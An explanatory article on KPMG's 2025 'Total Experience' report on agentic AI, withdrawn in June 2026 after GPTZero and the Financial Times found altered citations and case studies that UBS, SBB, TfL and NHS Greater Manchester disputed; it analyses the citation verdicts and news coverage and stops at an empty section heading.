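# The KPMG report on agentic AI withdrawn over hallucinated citations (June 2026)

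## What was the KPMG report, and how did its errors come to light?

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, published a free report on how companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to serve their customers. The following June GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined the report's 45 references and reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five accurately pointed to real sources. The Financial Times asked four of the organisations in the report, including the Swiss bank UBS, about KPMG's descriptions of their use of AI, and all four disputed them. The Swiss public news site Swissinfo republished the newspaper's article as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. KPMG took the report down and said it was reviewing how it came to publish it.

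### The report

*Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* was the 2025–26 edition of KPMG's Global Customer Experience Excellence study, a consumer survey that KPMG has run for sixteen years. The 2023–24 edition also focused on AI and drew on 81,725 interviews in 21 countries, according to Retail Times' *KPMG launches the Global Customer Experience Excellence Report 2023-24*.

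For *Total Experience* (2025), KPMG surveyed 80,594 consumers online in 16 countries. Each country's sample matched its population by age, gender and region. Respondents could rate only companies they had dealt with in the previous six months, but browsing a company's website counted. They scored each company on six qualities, which KPMG calls pillars: personalization, integrity, expectations, time and effort, resolution (how well the company puts problems right) and empathy. KPMG combined the six into one score and ranked the brands in each country, 2,684 in total. The hi-fi retailer Richer Sounds came first in the United Kingdom and the grocer H-E-B in the United States.

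GPTZero's investigation did not address these rankings. KPMG did summarise them loosely, announcing an improvement of 1–2 percent "across all markets and sectors" beside a table in which Türkiye's score fell by 2.4 percent and the American score barely moved. Any reader can catch this ordinary overstatement by looking at the table.

The errors were in the material KPMG added around the survey. Much of the report argues that companies should join up their dealings with customers, employees and partners, an aim KPMG calls "Total Experience", and that this will be made possible by agentic AI, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. To make the argument persuasive, KPMG needed examples of companies already using such systems, and it presented most of them in the report's fourth section, "Key Insights by Country and Region". Each of the 16 countries has a page there with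 local rankings, comments on the leading brands and case studies. A case study is usually one paragraph about a named company and the AI it supposedly uses.

All 45 of the report's footnotes belong to these case studies, two or three to a country. They lead to a single page of brief endnotes. One reads, in full, "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025." It gives a company, a title and a year, but no author or web address. GPTZero acknowledges that consulting firms commonly cite this way, which makes any source harder to trace, real or not. Longer case studies earlier in the report, on Emirates, Nike, the Czech bank Air Bank and H-E-B, have no notes.

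The report circulated in several national editions. GPTZero compared them and found them generally identical except for the foreword's signatories and the contact details on the back. Five partners of KPMG's Belgian firm, for instance, signed the Belgian edition. Websites were also adapted; the New Zealand page for KPMG's *Total Experience* opens with a few lines on rising costs and low confidence among local businesses. Some national firms also wrote their own reports under the study's name, such as KPMG's *The shift to agentic customer experience* (2025) in the United Kingdom, *The Big Shift* (2025) in Australia and *From CX to Total Experience* in Singapore. GPTZero's findings concern the global report and its local editions, not these separate national reports.

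### Who KPMG is, and why it gives reports away

KPMG is a network of member firms, each a separate legal entity, that share a name under licence. GPTZero puts its size at more than 250,000 people in 138 countries. KPMG International Limited, an English company, coordinates the network and leaves client work to the member firms. This structure makes it hard to say who was responsible for the report. According to the report's legal notice, "we" and "KPMG" may mean the whole network, KPMG International, one or more member firms, or some combination of these. The report lists contacts in every country it covers, but it names no authors apart from those who signed the foreword.

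*Total Experience* is what consulting firms call thought leadership, a free report that shows off a firm's expertise to attract clients, rather than one that a client commissions and pays for. According to the Financial Times article on Swissinfo, firms such as KPMG have produced hundreds of thought leadership pieces on AI in the past few years, while marketing themselves as advisers on how to adopt it responsibly. On the page before the report's country section, under the heading "How KPMG can help", KPMG offers to "deploy trusted AI and analytics", among other services.

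A false example does more damage in that setting than it might elsewhere. Suppose a manager at a mid-sized bank reads that UBS has AI agents working in investment advice and compliance. The manager will probably conclude that the technology works in a heavily regulated business and that competitors already have it, which are both reasons to hire a consultant. Because outsiders cannot see a bank's internal systems, the manager cannot easily check the claim and has to rely on KPMG and its footnote.

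The survey asked consumers what they thought of brands, not companies what software they ran, so it cannot show that companies were using AI agents if the report's examples fail. KPMG opened the country section by saying that AI agents were "already coordinating journeys" for customers in the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States, in fields from transport to health care. That statement has no footnote and rests mainly on the case studies. One footnote in the report also leads to a YouGov survey of Australian executives, in which 38 percent of those who prioritised AI were already implementing agentic AI. GPTZero accepts that this survey supports KPMG's sentence, but YouGov carried it out for Salesforce, which sells AI agents. Companies may still have been adopting the technology, but KPMG's examples were poor evidence of it.

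KPMG knew the risk in general terms. A table in *Total Experience* advises companies to "maintain a human in the loop on all AI and agentic AI applications". A consultant at KPMG's Irish firm has also written an explainer on why AI systems invent facts and figures, and warned that these can end up in news articles and important decisions.

### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An AI research tool connects an LLM to web search to gather sources and write a summary with references. A hallucination is false content that the system presents as fact. A hallucinated citation is a reference that the system has invented or altered, in whole or in part.

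An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. A system that detects a train cancellation, finds another route and changes the passenger's booking is an agent, but a chatbot that tells a passenger when the next train leaves is not. Many of the disputes over KPMG's case studies depend on this distinction, because a company may use AI, and even have issued a press release about it, without having any agents.

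The table below uses an entirely made-up example to show several ways citations can go wrong. In the example, a reporter named Maria Lindqvist did publish an article, "Ferry Operator Tests Delay Alerts", in *Coastal Transport News* in 2024. It describes how a company, Norhamn Ferries, uses software to predict late boats and text passengers.

| Failure | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | P. Okonjo. "Autonomous Agents at Sea". *Journal of Ferry Science*, 2024. | The author, the article and the journal do not exist. |
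| Merged sources | M. Lindqvist. "Port Opens New Terminal". *Coastal Transport News*, 2024. | Lindqvist's name is on another reporter's article. |
| Altered source | Norhamn Ferries. AI-driven Passenger Communication. *Coastal Transport News*, 2025. | A reader can guess which article this means, but the title and year are wrong and the company has taken the author's place. |
| Untraceable source | Norhamn Ferries. Digital Services. 2025. | The details are too vague to match any one page. |
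| Lack of claim support | Lindqvist's article, correctly cited, after the sentence "Norhamn's AI agents rebook passengers". | The article mentions neither agents nor rebooking. |

GPTZero uses the term "vibe citing" for the accidental creation of references that an LLM has invented, merged or paraphrased. The term excludes spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that people plausibly make. This definition is broad, and far fewer of KPMG's endnotes would count as hallucinations if the word covered only sources that do not exist.

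Claim support means that a cited source supports the sentence citing it, regardless of whether the reference is accurate. For a reader who wants to know what UBS does with AI, claim support matters more than the accuracy of the reference.

### How the errors came to light

GPTZero sells an AI Detector, which estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated, and a Hallucination Check, which searches online for each source in a reference list and flags those it cannot match. GPTZero says the Hallucination Check catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms, because it flags anything it cannot verify online. Flagged citations therefore need checking, since some may be real.

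Over the preceding year, GPTZero's investigators had used Hallucination Check on government reports, papers submitted to AI conferences, and research by Deloitte and EY, two of KPMG's Big Four rivals. They then began a series on reports found by an automated search pipeline, and the KPMG investigation was the second. GPTZero says little about how the pipeline selects reports. After it found the KPMG report, Hallucination Check flagged most of the 45 endnotes, and an in-house expert tried to find the real source behind each one. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* names Paul Esau as the investigation's author.

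GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and its article ends by inviting readers to try the tool. But it printed every endnote with a verdict and, in nearly every case, the closest real source it could find, so others can repeat the comparison. The Financial Times went beyond the references and checked the case studies with the organisations themselves.

The main dates are these:

- 28 October 2025: KPMG publishes the report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The editors call this the most specific date available; KPMG's document gives only the month.
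- By early June 2026: the Financial Times has GPTZero's findings and puts KPMG's claims to the organisations concerned. UBS says it will ask KPMG to remove the passage about it.
- Thursday 11 June: KPMG removes the report from some of its websites.
- Friday 12 June: GPTZero publishes its investigation.
- 12 and 13 June: other outlets take up the story.
- 30 June: the AI Incident Database creates its entry.

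The report had been public for more than seven months when KPMG removed it. Trade publications covered it in that time without noticing the problem; CXM's *KPMG's Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* called its 46 pages a "deep dive". The removal came a day before GPTZero's article, so KPMG first acted in response to private inquiries, not public criticism.

Most of the coverage that followed relied on the same two investigations, so the number of articles does not show how many people had checked the report. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* combined GPTZero's counts with the replies the Financial Times had obtained, and TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* relied mainly on GPTZero. Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (2026) and The Irish Times' *KPMG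 the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) followed on 13 June.

Some accounts also used stronger wording than GPTZero did. The Decoder's headline, *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, could be read as accusing KPMG of deliberate invention. GPTZero does not accuse KPMG of this; it suspects that people there copied an AI tool's output without checking it. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies*, describes the citations and case studies as "mostly fabricated or misattributed", whereas GPTZero had put the share of false or misattributed claims at around half. The OECD's summary is labelled as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database was more careful, and recorded that the system KPMG might have used and the extent of any AI involvement remained unconfirmed.

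## What was wrong with the 45 citations?

Most of KPMG's endnotes lead to a real web page but give the wrong title, and often the wrong author. GPTZero matched 33 of the 45 to a page and could not settle on a match for the other 12. It did not establish that any of the sources was made up.

### The style of the endnotes

A typical endnote in the KPMG report gives an organisation, a title, a publisher and a year. None of the 45 gives a web address or names a person as author. The notes usually list the company in the case study as the author, and often as the publisher too, as in "RBI. Digital Services Overview: ELBA Business Hub. RBI, 2024." Thirteen notes have no separate publisher.

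Most of KPMG's sources are pages on company websites, news sites and blogs, which are harder to find from such short notes than books or journal articles that readers can look up in a catalogue. A large company may have thousands of pages and can rename or remove any of them. Without a web address, a reader has to search for the title, and if the title is wrong, the reader can only guess from the company's name. The year helps little, because 39 of the 45 notes give 2025, the year the report came out, and only seven notes add a month.

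GPTZero says that finding the real sources took "extensive detective work" and some assumptions about what KPMG's writers had meant, so it describes the pages it found as potential matches.

### What GPTZero counts as a hallucination

GPTZero calls a reference a "vibe citation" if it probably came from generative AI, and judges this by errors that LLMs often make but people rarely make. Some of these errors are small, such as turning an author's initial into a first name. Missing locators, such as page numbers, do not count, because people leave them out too.

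GPTZero illustrates this with "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A citation that misspells the title as "Deep leaning" is only flawed, while one that credits the article to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in a journal called "Science & Nature" is a hallucination.

By this definition, KPMG's missing web addresses are not hallucinations. The definition also depends on cause, so calling an endnote a vibe citation implies both that it is wrong and that AI probably produced it.

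GPTZero's software applies a more mechanical rule. Shmatko and Esau explain in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work* that the tool compares a citation with possible sources on up to six points: title, authors, publisher, date, web address and DOI (a permanent identifier used mainly for academic papers). Title and authors carry the most weight, and if either doesn't match, the tool classes the citation as fake, even if the publisher and date are right. That rule suits academic references but is harsh on a short note citing a company web page.

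GPTZero published a gentler assessment of the KPMG report, with four possible verdicts and a stricter standard for "Hallucination" than it applies to academic papers. It did not define them, but it gave a reason for nearly every verdict it reached. The table below counts the verdicts and summarises the reasons.

| Verdict | Number | Endnotes | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 16 | 1, 2, 7, 9, 10, 12, 19, 20, 24–28, 41, 43, 44 | A real page matches, but the title and usually the author or date are wrong |
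| Unsure | 12 | 3, 5, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 23, 31, 37, 42, 45 | A real page matches, but the title is wrong |
| Unable to determine | 12 | 4, 6, 8, 17, 21, 22, 29, 30, 32–34, 36 | The note has too little detail to identify a page |
| Exist | 5 | 15, 35, 38–40 | The title matches a real page, or nearly does |

GPTZero based its published summary on these verdicts. It counted the five "Exist" entries as accurate citations, the 16 "Hallucination" and 12 "Unsure" entries as the 28 that altered a real source, and the remaining 12 as citations it could not trace.

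GPTZero applied the labels "Hallucination" and "Unsure" inconsistently. It marked citation 42 "Unsure" although it found both the title and the author wrong, but marked citation 19 a "Hallucination" when it found only the title wrong. Reclassifying either citation would change the count of 16 by one and leave the 28 unchanged.

### One example of each verdict

Three of the real pages are easy to compare with KPMG's notes. *BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration* (Coeckelbergs, 2025) covers a press conference about the French bank's use of AI. VERBUND, an Austrian electricity company, announced an investment in Qurrent, a Swedish software start-up. The Turkish bank İşbank published figures about its digital assistant, Maxi. For citation 6, GPTZero could suggest only a general page on the website of the Czech bank Česká spořitelna.

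| Endnote | Verdict | Title in KPMG's endnote | Title of the closest real page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hallucination | AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys | BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice |
| 5 | Unsure | Qurrent: AI-driven Renewable Energy Systems | VERBUND X Ventures leads investment in Swedish startup Qurrent: AI-powered platform for … renewable energy assets |
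| 6 | Unable to determine | George Internet Banking | Internet banking |
| 40 | Exist | Maxi, İşbank's Personal Assistant, Employs Its 400+ Capabilities … | Maxi, İşbank's personal assistant, employs its 400+ capabilities … |

Citation 9 gives the right publisher, The Banking Scene, and the right year, but it names BNP Paribas as the author. Coeckelbergs, the founder of The Banking Scene, wrote the article. The title in the endnote shares only the words "AI Integration" with the real one. It also includes the phrase "financial journeys", which appears nowhere in the article. KPMG uses that phrase in its own case study, where it describes the bank as creating "highly personalized and context-driven financial journeys".

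Twelve endnotes credit the company in the case study with something that another organisation published. City AM gives the example of a blog post about Transport for London (TfL) that KPMG credited to TfL, though a blogger in Surrey wrote it.

The Verbund title is much less wrong. GPTZero lists the real headline as "VERBUND X Ventures invests in AI start-up Qurrent for energy solutions", which has little in common with KPMG's title. But the press release on VERBUND's website has a longer headline, and KPMG's title resembles its second half. Someone in a hurry could have shortened it that way, so "Unsure" seems a fair verdict.

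GPTZero's list does not always give the title at the top of a web page, which can differ from the one in search results. Some of KPMG's other titles may therefore be closer to the originals than they appear in the list.

Citation 6 reads, in full, "Česká Spořitelna. George Internet Banking. 2025." George is the bank's online platform. KPMG's writers may have used the general page that GPTZero suggests, a press release, or a page that no longer exists. Other citations in this group are even vaguer, such as "Travel and Transportation Services — Slovak Lines", which could describe the bus company's entire website.

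The title in citation 40 matches the heading on İşbank's page except for capitalization, but KPMG's endnote dates the page to 2025. The bank published it on 18 January 2021. GPTZero did not mention the wrong date, which could mislead a reader because the page describes what Maxi could do in 2020, before tools like ChatGPT existed.

Even the "Exist" group contains mistakes. GPTZero found the wrong year in citations 15 and 38 and the wrong author in citation 35. The İşbank citation also has a date error, so only citation 39 in this group is correct in every detail. It gives the right organisation, title and year for a BBVA (2025) article about the digital assistant of the bank's Turkish subsidiary.

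These mistakes are small, and a reader could find all five pages from KPMG's notes. GPTZero's complaint about citation 35 is also debatable. It objected that KPMG had listed *FinTech Magazine* in place of the author, but it did not object to citation 38, where KPMG did the same with another magazine. Five is a fair count for practical purposes, although some of the five are not strictly accurate.

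Citation 38 has the correct title, but the source is irrelevant. It leads to Fast Company Middle East's *This e-commerce brand is leveraging tech to gain insights*, which is about the online retailer Trendyol. KPMG cited it in a case study of a different company, Hepsiburada.

### Formatting errors or hallucinations?

GPTZero acknowledges that most of the citations have a findable source. A defender of the report could therefore call the mistakes formatting errors, an argument GPTZero anticipates and partly accepts.

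GPTZero could have taken this defence further. Perhaps the first name in each endnote shows which case study the note belongs to, not who wrote the source. If so, the wrong authors that GPTZero found in 14 endnotes are not errors, and citation 23 is almost correct. It gives "Transforming Operations via Agentic AI" for a *Computer Weekly* article called "ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI". Some other titles read like descriptions of a page, such as "Phase 1 of Woven City Development: Press Release" for an announcement by Toyota. A wrong year may only be the year in which someone looked at the page, as GPTZero allows for citation 15.

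GPTZero judged the title wrong in 27 of the 28 altered citations, all except the one about ING. These errors are harder to excuse because a house style can reorder, repunctuate or omit parts of a reference, but it does not replace the words of a title.

The replacements also tend to suit KPMG's argument. At least five of KPMG's titles contain the term "AI" where the real title does not:

| Endnote | Title in KPMG's endnote | Real title |
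|---|---|---|
| 16 | Energy Management Solutions with AI | Enel Energy Management |
| 19 | AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications | JR East Joins MaaS Alliance |
| 20 | AI in Retail Ecosystems: Digital Innovation Insights | UNIQLO: Digital Transformation Strategy |
| 27 | AI Underwriting Transformation Using ALLFINANZ SPARK SaaS | Sun Life Philippines Goes Live with ALLFINANZ SPARK |
| 45 | AI Analytics with Scintilla | Introducing Scintilla |

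Six titles in KPMG's endnotes also contain "ecosystem" or "ecosystems", a word its case studies use often, but none of the real titles that GPTZero printed beside them does. These changes can mislead even readers who never look up the sources. Anyone skimming the endnotes would think that the Japanese railway company JR East had published something about AI, when it had announced that it was joining a transport association.

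GPTZero replies that the errors are "consistent, glaring, and unlikely to be human in origin". It adds that Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, also spoke of "formatting issues" when journalists found faulty references in a government report in May 2025. That comparison proves nothing about KPMG. The consistency of the errors is a better argument that AI made them, but a person can paraphrase a title too. Whether "hallucination" is the right word therefore depends partly on the separate evidence that KPMG used AI.

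The number of hallucinated citations also depends on the definition. If the cited source must not exist, GPTZero's table does not establish any, and if its matches are right, there can be at most 12, all among the notes it could not trace. There are 16 by the standard GPTZero adopted for KPMG, and there could be as many as 28 by its general definition, which includes paraphrased titles. GPTZero blurs this difference when it writes that at least 16 are hallucinations "according to our definition", because it had just used a stricter standard than its general definition.

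"Altered citations" describes the 28 citations more accurately than "formatting errors" or "hallucinations", and it leaves open how the changes happened. "Formatting errors" is too mild for titles that KPMG's report changed in substance, and "hallucinations" suggests to many readers that the cited sources don't exist.

### How news reports changed the numbers

Some of the confusion began with GPTZero, which wrote that 40 of the 45 citation titles "are fake". It counted every endnote outside the "Exist" group, including 12 for which it had no confident match. Without knowing the sources, it could not know that those titles were wrong. It also counted the ING title, which it described as similar to the real one. Without these 13, GPTZero's table supports a count of 27 wrong titles.

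City AM repeated the figure of 40 and made clear that it referred to titles. Enterprise DNA, a company blog, wrote that GPTZero had flagged 40 titles as "likely AI-generated hallucinations", but GPTZero had applied that label to only 16 citations. The post also made the same kind of mistake as KPMG's endnotes by getting a title wrong. It called KPMG's report "Rethinking Excellence in the Era of Agent AI" instead of *Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*.

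Other outlets treated untraceable sources as invented ones. TechRadar called some of the citations "totally fake". The Decoder correctly described most of them as loose paraphrases of real sources, but said that in some cases no matching original existed, whereas GPTZero had said only that it could not identify one. Engadget correctly reported the division into 5, 28 and 12, but also wrote of "fake footnotes all over the report".

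A reader who saw "40 fake titles" in one article and "fake footnotes" in another could easily think KPMG had invented 40 sources, though none of these outlets wrote that. Going Concern, an accounting news site, was more careful. It called the case "a tad more complicated" than that of KPMG's rival EY, whose report had cited clearly made-up sources. It also reprinted the first ten rows of GPTZero's table, which list a possible real page beside each endnote.

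## Were the report's examples of companies using AI true?

Several of the examples were not true. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) denied what KPMG had written about them, while Transport for London (TfL) and NHS Greater Manchester, part of England's public health service, objected in milder terms. GPTZero compared 33 of KPMG's footnoted claims with the closest sources it could find and judged that those sources did not support 14 of them. In most of the 14, KPMG had written about AI agents but the source mentioned none.

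### The four disputed claims

The Financial Times article on Swissinfo gives these replies from the four organisations' spokespeople:

| Organisation | What KPMG wrote | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | The bank "integrates AI agents across investment advisory, risk management, and compliance monitoring" | "factually incorrect" |
| SBB | AI agents help travellers "plan, book, and optimize journeys" | "not accurate" |
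| TfL | AI agents predict and manage congestion, personalise updates for commuters and coordinate different kinds of transport | "misleading" |
| NHS Greater Manchester | AI predicts which patients will return to hospital, sorts patients by urgency and automates referrals, and "intelligent agents work across multiple providers" | "doesn't really align" with the press release behind it |

The newspaper quoted only a few words from each spokesperson. UBS and SBB rejected the claims outright. TfL called the claim about it "misleading", so it could still be using AI in some other way. The NHS reply addressed only the mismatch between KPMG's claim and the press release.

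For UBS, KPMG cited a *FinTech Magazine* article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform. GPTZero found the article but no agentic behaviour in it. In Microsoft's (2025) account of the project, the two companies built a pair of AI assistants, together called UBS Red, for the staff who advise the bank's clients. An adviser preparing for a meeting can use Red to search about 60,000 investment and product documents that UBS had digitised, but the adviser still decides what to do with the answer.

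KPMG was therefore right that UBS had developed AI tools with Microsoft. But as Microsoft describes it, Red finds information and does not act on it. Microsoft did not list risk management or compliance monitoring among Red's uses.

UBS's denial probably means only that it had no AI agents doing the jobs KPMG described. In the same month as KPMG's report, UBS (2025) announced that it had more than 300 live uses of AI and that a new chief AI officer would "further optimize" its use of several kinds of AI, including agentic AI. That wording suggests the bank already had some agents, or wanted investors to think it did.

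The sources for the two transport claims are a page on SBB's website about journeys that combine several kinds of transport, and a blog post about using AI to improve transport in London. GPTZero found that neither source describes AI agents.

The NHS claim differs most from its source, Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's *Greater Manchester leads national roll out of a new AI solution* (2024). The press release describes software from Annalise.ai that examines chest X-rays and can detect up to 124 findings. When the software identifies a possible lung cancer, it alerts the medical team in under a minute so that a doctor can look at that X-ray sooner. Seven NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, were to adopt it, and three had done so when the release came out.

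The release weakly supports two parts of KPMG's claim. Moving suspicious X-rays up the queue is a narrow form of sorting patients by urgency, and seven trusts are "multiple providers". The release does not mention patients returning to hospital, automated referrals or agents. Neither KPMG's wording nor the Financial Times's slightly stronger version matches it. KPMG attributed all three tasks to "AI" and introduced intelligent agents in the next sentence, while the Financial Times attributed the tasks to AI agents.

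### GPTZero's examples

GPTZero discussed several other cases, starting with Verbund. KPMG said Verbund's AI agents analyze demand, weather forecasts and grid conditions, then shift power between solar, hydro and stored energy. It said the system also connects households, smart appliances and electric vehicles.

The closest source is Verbund's press release about its investment in Qurrent, a start-up whose software controls solar panels and batteries and trades their power on energy markets. Qurrent designed the software for commercial and industrial equipment. Verbund's managers called the investment a good fit with their strategy but did not announce that Verbund was using the software. GPTZero found no mention of AI agents, weather forecasts, smart appliances or electric vehicles in the release.

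KPMG presented an investor as the product's user and described a product for businesses as one for homes. GPTZero thinks KPMG made the second mistake again with the British supplier Octopus Energy, by describing its Kraken platform as if it worked at the level of individual households.

KPMG wrote that JR East's mobility as a service (MaaS) platform uses AI agents to recommend ways to travel, predict disruptions and suggest "value-added experiences". MaaS lets people plan, book and pay for different kinds of transport in one place. The endnote for the claim leads to a 2019 announcement that JR East was joining the MaaS Alliance, a Brussels-based association of public bodies and companies.

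JR East also published a Japanese version, *MaaS Alliance への加盟について* (2019), in which it said it wanted to exchange ideas with people working on MaaS in other countries and make Japanese projects better known. It had set up its MaaS department only that April, and a single platform for finding, booking and paying for journeys was still a goal. In the MaaS Alliance's English announcement, a JR East executive spoke of "exploring the potential of MaaS business".

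GPTZero points out that the announcement does not mention AI and came out about five years before companies could buy agentic AI. It concludes that KPMG's claims are "probably fabricated". The announcement is too old to support the claims. JR East could have introduced agents between 2019 and 2025, but KPMG gave no evidence that it did.

KPMG's claim about KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, may come from confusion over the word "agents". KPMG wrote that "using agents, KPN can autonomously resolve faults", improve its service and personalise support. The closest source is a Microsoft customer story about KPN's use of AI, and GPTZero found that the "agents" in it are people. Telecoms companies commonly use the word for customer service staff. KPMG also uses it for people elsewhere in the report, where it writes that the Japanese insurer Meiji Yasuda had "empowered agents with AI-driven tools".

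The Emirates example has no footnote, so it is not one of the 45 citations. In its comments on the British rankings, KPMG described "Sara" as a mobile chatbot that can talk to passengers, change their flights and answer questions. GPTZero says Sara is a robot assistant that Emirates introduced in 2023, and that it cannot change bookings. GPTZero accepts the claim about talking to passengers as partially true.

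KPMG's sentence about Sara is odd even without that correction, because it presents the chatbot as "physical AI", a term for AI that controls machines such as robots. Perhaps the original source described a mobile robot, meaning one that moves around, and a person or an AI tool changed this to a chatbot on a mobile phone. That would explain the wording, but not the claim that Sara could change flights.

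### How ordinary software became agentic AI

In most of these cases, the company had a real project involving software, but KPMG described it as AI agents at work. The actual project might be a search assistant, an X-ray reader, an investment or a plan. KPMG often overstated the project's scope too, for example by describing a tool for one medical test as a system for coordinating care across a region.

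KPMG defined "agentic AI" as systems that can sense, reason and act independently. Going by the published descriptions, neither UBS Red nor the Manchester tool meets that definition, because UBS Red answers advisers' queries and the Manchester tool marks X-rays for a doctor.

Qurrent is harder to judge. Its software controls equipment and trades power automatically, which someone could reasonably call an agent, although Verbund's press release does not use the word. GPTZero's stated objection is usually that a source does not mention agents, which can be too strict a test when a company describes an autonomous system in other terms. KPMG would still be wrong about Verbund, which had only invested in the software.

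KPMG's writers also distinguished plans from working systems in some of their examples. They wrote that agents "will" run services for Toyota and for a Swiss digital health network, and that agents "could" one day coordinate travel for the bus company Slovak Lines. But they used the present tense for UBS, SBB, TfL and JR East.

KPMG then generalized from these examples. It wrote that "mobility ecosystems" were emerging in Japan, the UK and Türkiye, with agents planning journeys and anticipating disruption. Its transport examples are TfL in the UK and JR East and Toyota in Japan, and its page on Türkiye has none. KPMG also wrote that AI agents were coordinating care between hospitals, insurers and pharmacies in France, Austria and Singapore, but of those three countries only France has a health case study, about the medical booking service Doctolib. Without the disputed examples, the report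 offers little evidence for either statement.

### How many claims had support?

GPTZero rated the claims attached to 33 of the 45 citations. It judged that the closest source supported 12 of these claims, partly supported seven and did not support 14. It did not rate the other 12 because it could not tell which source KPMG had meant.

GPTZero did not explain how it reached its overall estimate of "around half" fake or misattributed, and its table allows several answers:

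- Counting only the 14 unsupported claims gives 42 percent of the 33 that GPTZero rated.
- Adding the seven partly supported claims gives 21 of 33, or 64 percent.
- If the 12 unrated claims all turned out to have support, 14 of 45 would be unsupported, or 31 percent. If none did, the figure would be 26 of 45, or 58 percent.

"Around half" is a fair summary of that range, but "fake or misattributed" is too strong for some of the claims it covers. Some of the partly supported claims have minor faults. KPMG gave Doctolib more than 80 million users and 300,000 healthcare professionals, which GPTZero thinks are old figures, since Doctolib now claims 90 million and 500,000. GPTZero also rated the Mercedes-Benz claim as only partly supported, but the reason it gave was that the source was of poor quality, which is different from saying that the source doesn't support the claim.

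At least one of the 14 claims counted as unsupported may have support. KPMG wrote that the insurer Sun Life Philippines had started using a Munich Re platform that automates underwriting, which is deciding whom to insure and at what price. GPTZero objected that the source does not directly mention agentic AI and that the platform does not appear to be agentic, but KPMG's case study did not mention agents either.

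GPTZero gave no reason for rejecting the claim about the German retailer Otto, so readers have to compare the texts themselves to judge whether it was right. The footnote for the Turkish retailer Hepsiburada leads to an article about its rival Trendyol, and GPTZero suggests that the footnote was placed two paragraphs too late. KPMG discusses Trendyol elsewhere on the same page, so this could be a layout mistake.

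The labels can also make KPMG's report look more accurate than it is. A claim is labelled "Support" if the source contains it, even if the claim is untrue. One of the 12 supported claims, about an agentic AI platform from AUSTRIACARD, cites the company's own product announcement. GPTZero did not ask companies what they used, and it described its findings as selective. It also gave each citation one label, although a case study may contain four or five statements and its footnote may have been meant for only one.

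The unrated claims may be true. For Grab, a transport and delivery company in Singapore, the closest page GPTZero found is titled "Grab deploys agentic AI to empower merchants and driver partners". For the Mexican bank BBVA México, it found a page by the BBVA group about building agentic AI assistants. The titles don't prove KPMG's claims, but they suggest that some of the agents it described may have existed.

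GPTZero found full support less often for passages in KPMG's report that mention AI agents than for those that do not. Of the 33 passages it rated, 24 mention agents or agentic AI, not counting headings. GPTZero found full support for five of those 24, partial support for six and none for 13. It found full support for seven of the nine passages that do not mention agents. These included KPMG's accounts of a checkout-free supermarket, a home energy scheme and a fitness app.

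Some of this difference comes from GPTZero's method, since GPTZero fails a passage about AI agents if the cited source never mentions them. Still, a reader could have trusted most of KPMG's examples of ordinary technology but few of its examples of agentic AI, the subject of the report.

### Did accurate references go with supported claims?

GPTZero did not combine its ratings of support with its verdicts on the references. The following count is calculated here from GPTZero's data, by matching the two tables citation by citation:

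| Verdict on the reference | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported | Not rated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Exist | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Unable to determine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| All citations | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 45 |

Claims whose references GPTZero accepted were fully supported no more often than claims with hallucinated references. One of the five claims in the "Exist" row had full support, compared with six of the 16 in the "Hallucination" row.

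Five references are far too few to show that accurate references go with worse claims, since changing a single label would move that share by 20 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that a reference's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the claim was sound. For example, KPMG's reference for UBS has the correct title of a real article, but the bank called the claim factually incorrect. Its reference for Nike has the wrong title and author, but GPTZero found that the source supports what KPMG wrote about the company's fitness apps.

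Accurate references still matter, because nobody can test a claim against a source they cannot find.

### The figure of 55 percent

Near the start of the report, KPMG stated that 55 percent of chief executives ranked AI "as their top investment priority". It attributed the figure to "KPMG research" without a footnote. GPTZero compared it with CEO Outlook, KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month. In that survey, 71 percent considered AI "a top investment priority", up from 64 percent in 2024, so the 55 percent figure matches neither year.

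GPTZero acknowledges that discrepancies like this one may have a plausible explanation. One possible explanation is the wording. A chief executive can have several top priorities but only one that comes first, so a question about "their top" priority should produce a lower number than one about "a top" priority. The 55 percent could also come from a different KPMG survey, or from chief executives in one industry or region.

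KPMG's 55 percent figure is also evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because 71 percent would have better supported its claim that AI had moved "firmly to center stage". But KPMG did not name the survey, so readers cannot tell whether 55 percent is a mistake or the answer to a different question.

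## How do language models come to write references and claims like these?

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. Without looking up sources, it can combine an author, a title and a journal that don't belong together. An AI research tool uses real web pages, but it can still rewrite their titles, confuse one company with another and exaggerate the pages' contents. KPMG's errors look more like a research tool's, although people can make some of them too.

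### Writing from memory

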